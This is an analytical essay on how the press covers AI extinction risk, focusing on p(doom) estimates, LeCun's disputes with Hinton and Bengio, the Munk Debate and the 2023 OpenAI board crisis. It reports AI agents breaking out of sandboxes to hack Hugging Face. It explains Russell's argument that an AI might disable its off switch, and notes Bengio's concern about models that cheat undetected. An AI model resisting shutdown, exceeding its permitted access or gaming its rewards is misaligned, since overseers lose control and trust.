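Ordinary words are vague too, and their vagueness is harder to notice. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, points out that "I'm optimistic" can stand for very different odds. A climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call the risk in their field "high", though only the AI researcher means that everybody may die. King recommends simply telling a general audience that AI is risky, but a reader replied that this invites the answer that all technologies are risky and people are still alive. The difference is then hard to explain without mentioning probability.

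Giving a number also commits the speaker to a position that can be compared with later ones. Readers could see that Hendrycks had changed his mind because he had given a figure before. If he had said "concerned" both times, nobody could have told. A wide range commits the speaker to less. Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's suggestion of more than 10% and less than 90%, which still rules out the view that extinction is too unlikely to bother with.

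Asking for a number also speeds up conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of talking to someone who works at a frontier AI company. An answer below 1% suggests starting with the basic arguments, while 80% suggests moving on to what the person should do about it. Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his podcast *Doom Debates* for a number, concedes that the answer may carry only about one bit of information, roughly whether someone falls between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from this. He thought a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said he was above 90% and Ball had said he was below 0.1%.

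The defence has some of the faults that critics describe. Its author, whose own p(doom) is about 80%, assumes that anyone below 1% either doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Many of the superforecasters were below 1% even after spending months on the arguments. The author also doesn't think the expression "p(doom)" is particularly worth spreading.

The question works best when the interviewer can follow up. Defenders of the question value the number mainly because the interviewer can then ask "why?", and Shapira's guests have an hour or more to answer. A newspaper reader can't ask a follow-up, so the reporter has to ask it. In 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios observed that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab. Outside, people hear it as they would hear an airline's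 head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An article can make clear which of these the speaker means only if the reporter has asked.

A reporter with time for one follow-up should probably ask "The probability of what?" That question would have prevented the confusion over Christiano, who had already written out the answer. "Christiano thinks there is a 20% chance that most people will die within ten years of powerful AI" is too long for most headlines, but it would fit easily into an article's first paragraph.

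## Yann LeCun as the standing opponent

Reporters who quote a scientist's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe usually also want a scientist who disagrees, and since 2023 that has often been Yann LeCun. He is as eminent as the people he contradicts, speaks bluntly, and doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity. Many headlines about his dispute with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio contain little more than a nickname and an insult, although the dispute has real technical content.

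### The three "godfathers"

The three men were colleagues long before they disagreed in public. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs a few years later. The three shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. People began calling them the "godfathers of A.I." after the award, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

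Fortune, which published Taylor's article, has kept using the nickname for all three men. In May 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) was about LeCun, and a week later *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was about Bengio. That September, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) was about Hinton. Five days later, Fortune covered LeCun again, as a godfather with "zero concerns" about human extinction. Anyone who read only the headlines might have attributed these conflicting views to one man.

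The nickname also gives the same authority to statements on very different subjects. A prize for work on neural networks is good evidence that someone understands how the models work, but weaker evidence that they can predict how companies will use them or what will happen to jobs. LeCun made a similar point in April 2026, when he said that even leaders in AI were not qualified to predict employment, as reported in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026).

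Editors can also apply the "godfather" label more broadly. In September 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), with "AI godfathers" in the headline. The summary underneath listed Hinton, Bengio and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and the article did not mention LeCun.

Some of the quarrel took place on social media, where reporters could easily find quotes. In October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that Hinton, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Hinton has complained there that LeCun gives great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. The complaint is fair coming from Hinton, who lowers his own p(doom) to allow for his colleagues' doubts. But an expert who averages in other experts' views tells readers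 less about his own, so it isn't obvious that LeCun should do the same.

### From "ridiculous" to "deluded"

LeCun's best-known phrase on the subject comes from a press event in Paris on June 13, 2023, where he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor's headline contrasted the phrase with a survey, reporting that almost half of chief executives feared that AI could destroy humanity, "but one 'A.I. godfather'" disagreed.

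The survey covered 119 chief executives at a Yale event, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. 42% of them thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen and they weren't worried. LeCun therefore agreed with the majority, although the headline made him look like a lone dissenter.

In 2026 LeCun's opponent in the headlines was often Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In Business Today, LeCun "slams" Amodei as someone who "knows absolutely nothing". In Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), he "takes aim at AI's doom machine". Angelo's headline, from the same week, uses the phrase "extremely destructive". All three articles were about forecasts of job losses. Capacity's "doom machine" was a set of predictions about office work, so a word that readers associate with extinction had spread to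 a dispute about the labour market.

Capacity praised LeCun as "a calm, dissenting voice" and quoted his warning that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". The warning is reasonable, but LeCun also has an interest, because he founded AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI and would benefit if the current kind turned out to be a dead end.

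On October 1, 2026, Fortune published an interview with LeCun, Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline added that he "says Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is 'deluded'". LeCun used both quoted phrases, but neither was quite about extinction. His "zero concerns" were about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But he also said that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, so the "zero concerns" part of the headline isn't very misleading.

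"Deluded" is more of a problem, because a reader of the headline would assume that it referred to Amodei's views on extinction. In the article, LeCun calls Amodei "completely deluded" straight after saying that he tried to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, but was "totally into it". LeCun may have meant extinction as well. While he was still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder. In the same post he called Amodei a doomer and suggested that he was dishonest, morally corrupt or convinced of his own superiority. Fortune put the insult in its October 2026 headline even though it was not new.

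Other outlets then made the insult more prominent. A day later The Next Web published Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, though its summary did mention that LeCun blamed the incidents on poor containment. The Argentine site El Destape ran Bruno (2026), *Está delirando* ("He is delirious"), and its headline described a "duro cruce", or harsh clash, between two world authorities. Amodei had not taken part, and LeCun had made his comments to a reporter over tea in a New York café. The French version, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, was gentler about Amodei, saying in its headline that he "se fait des illusions" (is fooling himself). But its summary also described a head-on collision between two radically different visions.

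### What LeCun and his critics disagree about

LeCun doubts that language models will become as intelligent as people. He also doubts that a machine that intelligent would want to rule people. He could be right about one and wrong about the other, but headlines present them as a single claim.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. LeCun thinks a system trained this way lacks a working understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan. He would rather train a "world model" on video and other sensory data. The model would predict the result of a possible action in simplified form, and the system would choose the action whose predicted result best met its objectives.

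In talks around 2023 he supported his doubts with a short calculation. Suppose that each token has an independent probability *e* of taking an answer somewhere it can't recover from. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful, because a model's errors aren't independent and it can correct earlier mistakes. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system whose errors piled up as the formula predicts could hardly have done that. LeCun can still reply that a proof consists of symbols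 and shows little about whether a machine could tidy a kitchen.

LeCun's forecasts about language models have not done well so far. In June 2023 he predicted that they would soon be obsolete, but they still underpinned all the leading AI models in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He told an audience at Davos that month that they would never reach humanlike intelligence, a claim that progress short of that level can't refute.

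LeCun's other argument applies to machines of any design. He thinks people want power because they evolved in groups where status helped them, and machines have no such history. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American. In Paris he called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", and added that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch.

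Hinton and Bengio think a machine may work out for itself that certain things are useful for almost any goal, even if it has no human-like ambition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so a clever enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Hinton told an interviewer that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", in the words of Ma's headline. Bengio talks about machines with their own "preservation goals".

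The coffee robot example shows that LeCun can't settle the matter by pointing to evolution, but not that extinction is likely. A robot might have a reason to disable its off switch and stronger reasons not to, and killing everyone would be an implausible way to make sure it could fetch coffee. Konstantinou's point that someone can cross the street without conquering the city applies here too.

LeCun also proposes giving the machine extra objectives that work as guardrails, so that it has to fetch the coffee without hurting or obstructing anybody. Bengio doubts that present methods can do this reliably. According to 董, he warned in September 2026 that companies might only be hiding the problem by rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught. The main technical disagreement between the two men is probably whether engineers can write guardrails that hold, and check that they hold, but none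 of the headlines about LeCun mentions it.

The two sides disagree less about the recent incidents than the coverage suggests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes meant to contain them. Hinton said of AI systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." Both men describe a machine that pursues an assigned goal with little regard for anything else. LeCun concludes that companies should build better sandboxes, while Hinton concludes that such machines will be dangerous once they are smarter than the people trying to contain them. Gomez, who called the models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made, still agreed with LeCun that weak containment had caused the summer's break-ins.

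Part of the dispute is about how companies will behave. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," LeCun said in Paris. That assumes companies will recognise the danger in time and that none will build it anyway. Bengio thinks companies are racing one another for dominance. LeCun himself told Fortune in 2026 that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes his confidence in them harder to understand.

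LeCun also compared AI with the turbojet. Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, because nobody had invented them yet, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. They did so partly by studying failures, a method Yudkowsky had ruled out in his TIME essay for AI much smarter than people. The comparison therefore persuades only those who already think early failures will be small.

### The Munk Debate

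LeCun and Bengio argued some of this in person on June 22, 2023, in a sold-out hall in Toronto, at the Munk Debates, a public debate series run by a Canadian charitable foundation. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

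Bengio had the best argument for the motion. He said language models had improved much faster than most researchers expected, so people might have less time to prepare than they thought, and they wouldn't prepare for a risk they refused to acknowledge. This argument doesn't depend on knowing how a catastrophe would happen. Tegmark said that AI had a larger "blast radius" than any other technology. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast MLST, objected that Tegmark never gave a credible account of how such a catastrophe would happen.

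Mitchell made much the same objection on stage, and it was probably the strongest point against the motion. She called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation and compared it with earlier panics about new technology. The claim that AI threatens everyone's existence depends on several steps, and she wanted evidence for them. She was less convincing when she argued that a highly intelligent machine would know what people wanted. It might know this and not care, just as people understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

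LeCun argued that engineers would improve AI step by step and wouldn't be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control. He and Mitchell also said AI could help protect humanity from other existential risks. This is a good reason to build AI, but it doesn't settle whether AI is itself an existential risk.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end. A result of 61% to 39% appeared briefly on the screen, and the organisers then collected votes by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the final swing as three percentage points against the motion, which implies a vote of 64% to 36%.

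LeCun and Mitchell won their Munk Debate because the side that gains votes wins, but nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Someone who heard only that LeCun had beaten Bengio would misjudge what the audience thought.

The swing is also too small to prove much. Nobody knows how many people replied to the email, and if a few Bengio supporters didn't, that could account for it. The swing is a net figure, so it doesn't show that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, despite the notice in Munk Debates (2023). If 13% had moved towards LeCun's side and 10% towards Bengio's, the swing would have been the same.

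### What a yes-or-no motion leaves out

The motion was that AI research poses an existential threat. It did not specify how likely or how soon, so people with very different opinions fell on the same side, as this rough sorting shows.

| Opinion | Likely vote |
|---|---|
| Extinction is almost certain unless companies stop | Yes |
| There is a 5% chance of extinction this century | Yes, if 5% counts as a threat |
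| Machines won't rebel, but terrorists could use AI to make a deadly virus | Yes |
| Machines will outsmart people, and engineers will keep them safe | No |
| Machines won't come close to human intelligence for a very long time | No |
| Extinction is a distraction, and AI needs strict laws because of the harm it does now | No |

LeCun belongs in the fourth row. He said in Paris that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Someone in the last row would vote with him but disagree with him about almost everything a government might do, because he opposed rules that would hold up AI research.

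The organisers described a broader topic than the motion covered, listing deepfakes, mass propaganda and the power of the companies that control AI before the loss of human control. People who came because of deepfakes could not vote on that issue. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, had also interviewed all four speakers separately, in conversations that didn't need to end in a yes or a no, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published them.

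### A debate that never took place

Three years later, on September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to "a debate anywhere, anytime", which led to an argument about whether such debates are useful. Pinker had doubted stories of AI catastrophe in print since 2018. Alexander helped write a 2025 scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity, and puts the chance of extinction somewhere between one in five and one in three.

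Pinker refused, writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) that public debates "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they turn a complicated issue into a choice between two answers, reward clever put-downs and draw on the psychology of dominance, and that the result depends on who bought tickets. He had taken part in only one, itself a Munk Debate, in 2015. Malcolm Gladwell, on the opposing side, began by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's team won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much.

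Alexander agreed that debates were bad for finding the truth. "But I didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth," he replied on October 6. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after every sentence. He also described, with some comic exaggeration, the podcasters and debating societies that had rushed to offer to host it. They were probably eager because two famous people who disagree can fill an hour without any reporting.

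The letters that replaced the debate were more informative than most debates. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He described an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn many things about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. He also reviewed Pinker's old forecasts, including a remark from 2023 that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". Readers could look these up for themselves, which would have been hard for an audience in a concert hall.

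Pinker's point about experiments is serious, since even a brilliant machine may have to wait for laboratory results. But that wait limits how fast an AI could gain power more than how much power it could eventually have.

Writing didn't end the feud, however. Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), is a 52-minute read by Quillette's estimate, and its first heading uses Alexander's "Really? Really?" against him. Hollis Robbins then judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). The piece is a joke, but Robbins observes in it that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and don't want a ban. A debate motion about extinction would have put them on opposite sides and hidden that agreement.

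### Is the pairing false balance?

The usual evidence that balance can mislead comes from climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 news articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the articles that dealt with the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, and 35% covered both but emphasised human causes. About 6% covered only the human contribution, and another 6% emphasised doubts about it. Scientific assessments over the same period had increasingly agreed that people were warming the planet, so the typical article made the experts look more divided than they were.

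That study measured articles, not their effect on readers. Koehler (2016) tested the effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions with a strong consensus from questions without one. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even when nearly all of them agreed.

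The participants had the correct numbers in front of them, and the paired comments still affected their judgement. Newspaper readers who see LeCun quoted against Hinton rarely get any numbers, so the effect on them might well be larger. But the participants were reading about unfamiliar panels, while many newspaper readers have already heard of AI risk and may have made up their minds.

Neither study fully applies to AI, because the surveys show that AI researchers are divided about extinction. In September 2026, when Sam Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk were all calling for slower development, an article without someone like LeCun would have left out a large body of opinion.

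Whether a pairing is false balance also depends on what the two people disagree about. Most researchers agree with LeCun that AI probably won't kill everyone, but the surveys' median estimate of about 5% suggests that most don't agree with him that the risk is too small to plan for. The same two quotes can be fair in an article about one of these questions and misleading in an article about the other, and "Is AI an existential threat?" could mean either.

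It also matters which two people a reporter chooses. If an article quotes only LeCun, whom lists put below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky, who is above 90%, a reader might guess that a typical expert is near the middle, at 45%, which is nine times the survey median of 5%. The median researcher is much closer to LeCun in percentage points but closer to Yudkowsky in ratio, since 5% is at least 500 times LeCun's supposed figure and only about an eighteenth of 90%. Both of them are unusual, and readers would learn almost nothing about the people in between.

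No known study has counted how often reporters pair LeCun with Hinton, Yudkowsky or anyone else. The headlines show that the pairing is popular with editors, but not what share of coverage uses it.

### People who fit neither side

A two-sided story has no obvious place for critics who think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a growing conflict, based partly on identity, between people concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people concerned about its future risks. LeCun belongs to neither group, so when he appears as the skeptic, readers can get the impression that the only alternative to fearing extinction is to be fairly relaxed about AI.

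*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, takes the third position. Its headline continues, "We should – but not for the reasons they give". Samrat X and Sharma suspected that executives who called for a slowdown were serving their own interests, but they also warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist, is hard to place for a similar reason. He agrees with LeCun that people needn't worry about extinction by 2030, and wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) to say so after Jacob Coxon's appearance on CNN. In the same article, he insists that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. An editor could use the headline alone to present Marcus as a second LeCun, or the rest of the article to present him as a critic of the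 industry whom LeCun might well call alarmist.

Who's-who lists explicitly sort people into camps. The summary of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a guide to the "global fight" over AI, put Amodei against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the warnings nonsense. The French edition translated "doomers" as "alarmistes", and the Portuguese edition used "céticos", or skeptics, which is the usual English word for LeCun's side.

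Researchers with middling estimates are the least useful on such a list. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and spends the week testing a monitoring program can't represent either camp, and would have to explain why a small chance is worth a career. Even a famous person can be hard to place. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, which put him closer to LeCun than to Amodei in Fortune's account. By September he was among the executives asking for AI to slow down. A reporter could put him on either side of a story, depending on which statement they used.

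## The OpenAI board dispute of November 2023

Reporters have also explained events as conflicts between people who fear AI and people who welcome it. The best-known case is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Within two days, several major outlets had described it as part of a clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists" or "boomers". Former directors and executives have since explained the decision in interviews and under oath, so readers can compare the early story with later evidence.

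### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and the board had a duty to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefited humanity, whatever that cost investors. The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

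On Friday Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him. The board's public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues a new laboratory. By the afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman returned on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

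### Doomers, boomers and accelerationists

On Saturday, November 18, The Washington Post wrote that the split between Altman and Sutskever "mirrors a larger rift in the world of advanced AI" (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*). Fortune reported the same day that a leading theory of the firing involved a "schism between 'accelerationists' and the 'doomers'" (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*). On November 19, The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) with the subheading "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance".

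That weekend, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the dismissal ended a power struggle between "the company's two ideological extremes". *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) quoted them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on November 20. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), an opinion piece published before Altman's return, blamed "a tiny group of doomsayers". Portside's *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now* reproduces a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost."

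Several writers also used religious language, as reviewers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book did two years later. The Post described "a near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control. On November 22 the New Statesman published *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* (Dunn, 2023). The Nation published *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*.

The word "accelerationist" comes from the "effective accelerationism" movement. The Economist named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as the movement's leader, called its supporters "boomers" and said they play down fears of an AI apocalypse. Altman doesn't fit the description well. In May 2023 he had asked Congress to regulate AI and signed the statement on extinction. Lichtenberg and Ivanova counted him as an accelerationist because he had compared AI to "the Star Trek computer I was always promised", while The Economist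 thought he sympathised with both boomers and doomers.

The Economist also divided doomers from boomers by business interest. It described doomers as rich companies with an early lead and proprietary models, and boomers as smaller companies that were catching up and preferred open-source software. OpenAI was the clearest example of the first group. By that definition, Altman, who ran OpenAI, was in the same camp as the doomers on its board who had fired him.

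### Who spoke and who stayed silent

The directors said almost nothing in public. Toner declined to comment when Platformer's Casey Newton emailed her, and D'Angelo did not reply to the Post, which quoted an interview he had given Forbes in January. The Post took Sutskever's views from a podcast. It could not reach Altman or Brockman, but Brockman had already posted his version of events on X.

The Post quoted four outsiders by name, three investors and the chief executive of the software company Box, and took all four quotes from posts on X. One of the investors, Ron Conway, called the dismissal "a Board coup" and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Fortune used the same post. The claim that the power struggle was about commerce and safety came from unnamed people "familiar with the matter".

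The board said very little about why it had removed Altman, and reporters had a familiar conflict frame that seemed to explain it. A University of Edinburgh essay later observed that the lack of clear reasons had encouraged speculation about ideology. Newton thought the board's silence had also made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story".

Evidence against the two-camp story was available from the second day. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a "breakdown in communication". On Sunday Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". The Post printed Lightcap's denial in the same article that described a "larger rift". TIME also reported the denial, shortly after writing that "the skeptics won out", apparently meaning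 people wary of releasing AI.

But neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the decision, and Lightcap's memo said that executives had been "completely surprised" by it. Sutskever, who had taken part, told employees that removing Altman was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefited everyone. Some thought he meant Altman was moving too fast. A reporter that weekend had no good way to tell which account was right.

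Some articles were suitably cautious about the board's reasons. The Economist called them "unclear", and Lichtenberg and Ivanova described them as "shrouded in mystery". But The Economist gave the possible reasons two sentences and the two camps most of the article. The Asia Business Daily then relayed the account to Korean readers in *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, with a headline that presented the culture-war explanation as The Economist's conclusion.

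Reuters reported another explanation based on AI risk. Its anonymous sources said that a new OpenAI system called Q* could do basic mathematics, and that this might have contributed to the dismissal. Some observers saw this ability as a step towards AGI. Other sources soon doubted this explanation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023).

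### What the directors and executives said later

Toner gave the Wall Street Journal a partial explanation on December 7, 2023, saying the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The lawyers found that the board's original statement was accurate, but also that the board had acted without a full inquiry and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released the full report, and the summary came from a committee of directors who wanted Altman to stay. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) said that "we still have little idea what happened". In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about his own investigation, Farrow said some people at OpenAI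 felt that things had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented.

Toner gave her first examples in May 2024, on a podcast that Fortune (2024) covered. Many more came out later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who now runs a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins, and the court allowed questions about Altman's dismissal. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

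Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, accused him of "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) covered her testimony about a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's evidence, and Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* covered Sutskever's. The table sorts the main statements by subject.

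| Person or firm | Altman's candour and management | AI risk | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | The board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | He repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Fortune (2024) |
| Sutskever | Altman lied and set executives against one another | His conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" | Reuters, Republic World |
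| Murati | He told different people opposite things | He wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board | Khaleej Times, Dupré |
| McCauley | The directors doubted what he told them, and other people were copying his dishonesty | The stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher | The Mendocino Voice |
| WilmerHale | Trust between Altman and the board had broken down | Product safety and the pace of development were not reasons for the decision | OpenAI |

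These are mostly accusations by people who had fallen out with Altman, and two of them, Sutskever and Murati, now run AI companies of their own. Altman denied on the witness stand that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

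### How well the two-camp story holds up

The two-camp story poorly explained why the directors acted. None of the later accounts in the table describes a board that fired Altman for building AI too fast. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" and listed concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A fuller version in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds complaints from two senior managers and his "manipulation of board processes". The board's vague sentence on the first day was closer to these reasons than the theories reporters used to explain it.

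The directors may have had reasons to play down AI safety afterwards, since commentators were already blaming doomers for nearly destroying the company. The best evidence that they didn't is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors before the dismissal. He begins it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that much of the material came from Murati and that he hadn't checked it with other people it concerned. The memo is therefore weaker proof that Altman lied, but it still shows what the directors were reading before they voted.

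AI risk was still relevant. One of the most specific accusations concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release in late 2022. According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, cited in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to the model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the account is accurate, the incident involved both honesty and safety.

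Someone with a very low p(doom) could object to a false report about a safety review, just as a hospital board could fire a director for misreporting infection checks without thinking that surgery is too dangerous. Someone who expected AGI soon would probably consider the false report more serious. In 2023, Sutskever thought Altman shouldn't "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Hao's reporting, quoted in Fortune (2025). Sutskever was trying to build AGI himself, and he objected to Altman being in charge of it.

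The early coverage was right about some of the directors' backgrounds. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, as Platformer reported, and the think tanks that employed them received money from Open Philanthropy. The grant-maker had also given OpenAI $30 million and obtained a board seat, which Toner later took over. McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Daily Beast, although an OpenAI spokesman had said that no director was an effective altruist. The Daily Beast overstated the connection when it wrote that all the remaining directors had links to the movement, because it named none for D'Angelo. He also voted to remove Altman, which weakens any explanation based on effective altruism.

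Some of the quarrels before and after the dismissal also fit the two-camp story. Altman had reportedly confronted Toner about an academic paper that he thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic, and allegedly tried to get her off the board. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic during the weekend after the dismissal. He opposed it, but the others were more receptive.

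Hao has kept to the ideological explanation. Her book *Empire of AI* attributes the dismissal to a rift over how OpenAI should reach AGI, according to Big Think. Her view deserves some weight, since the Atlantic article alone drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. OpenAI's staff had disagreed for years about products and caution. That disagreement may explain why the company was so tense, but not why Murati, who was responsible for much of the technology, complained about Altman's honesty.

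Roose's column describes the result of the dispute more accurately than its cause. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and the people most worried about catastrophe had lost their power to stop the company. But the dispute had started over something else.

### Corrections and second thoughts

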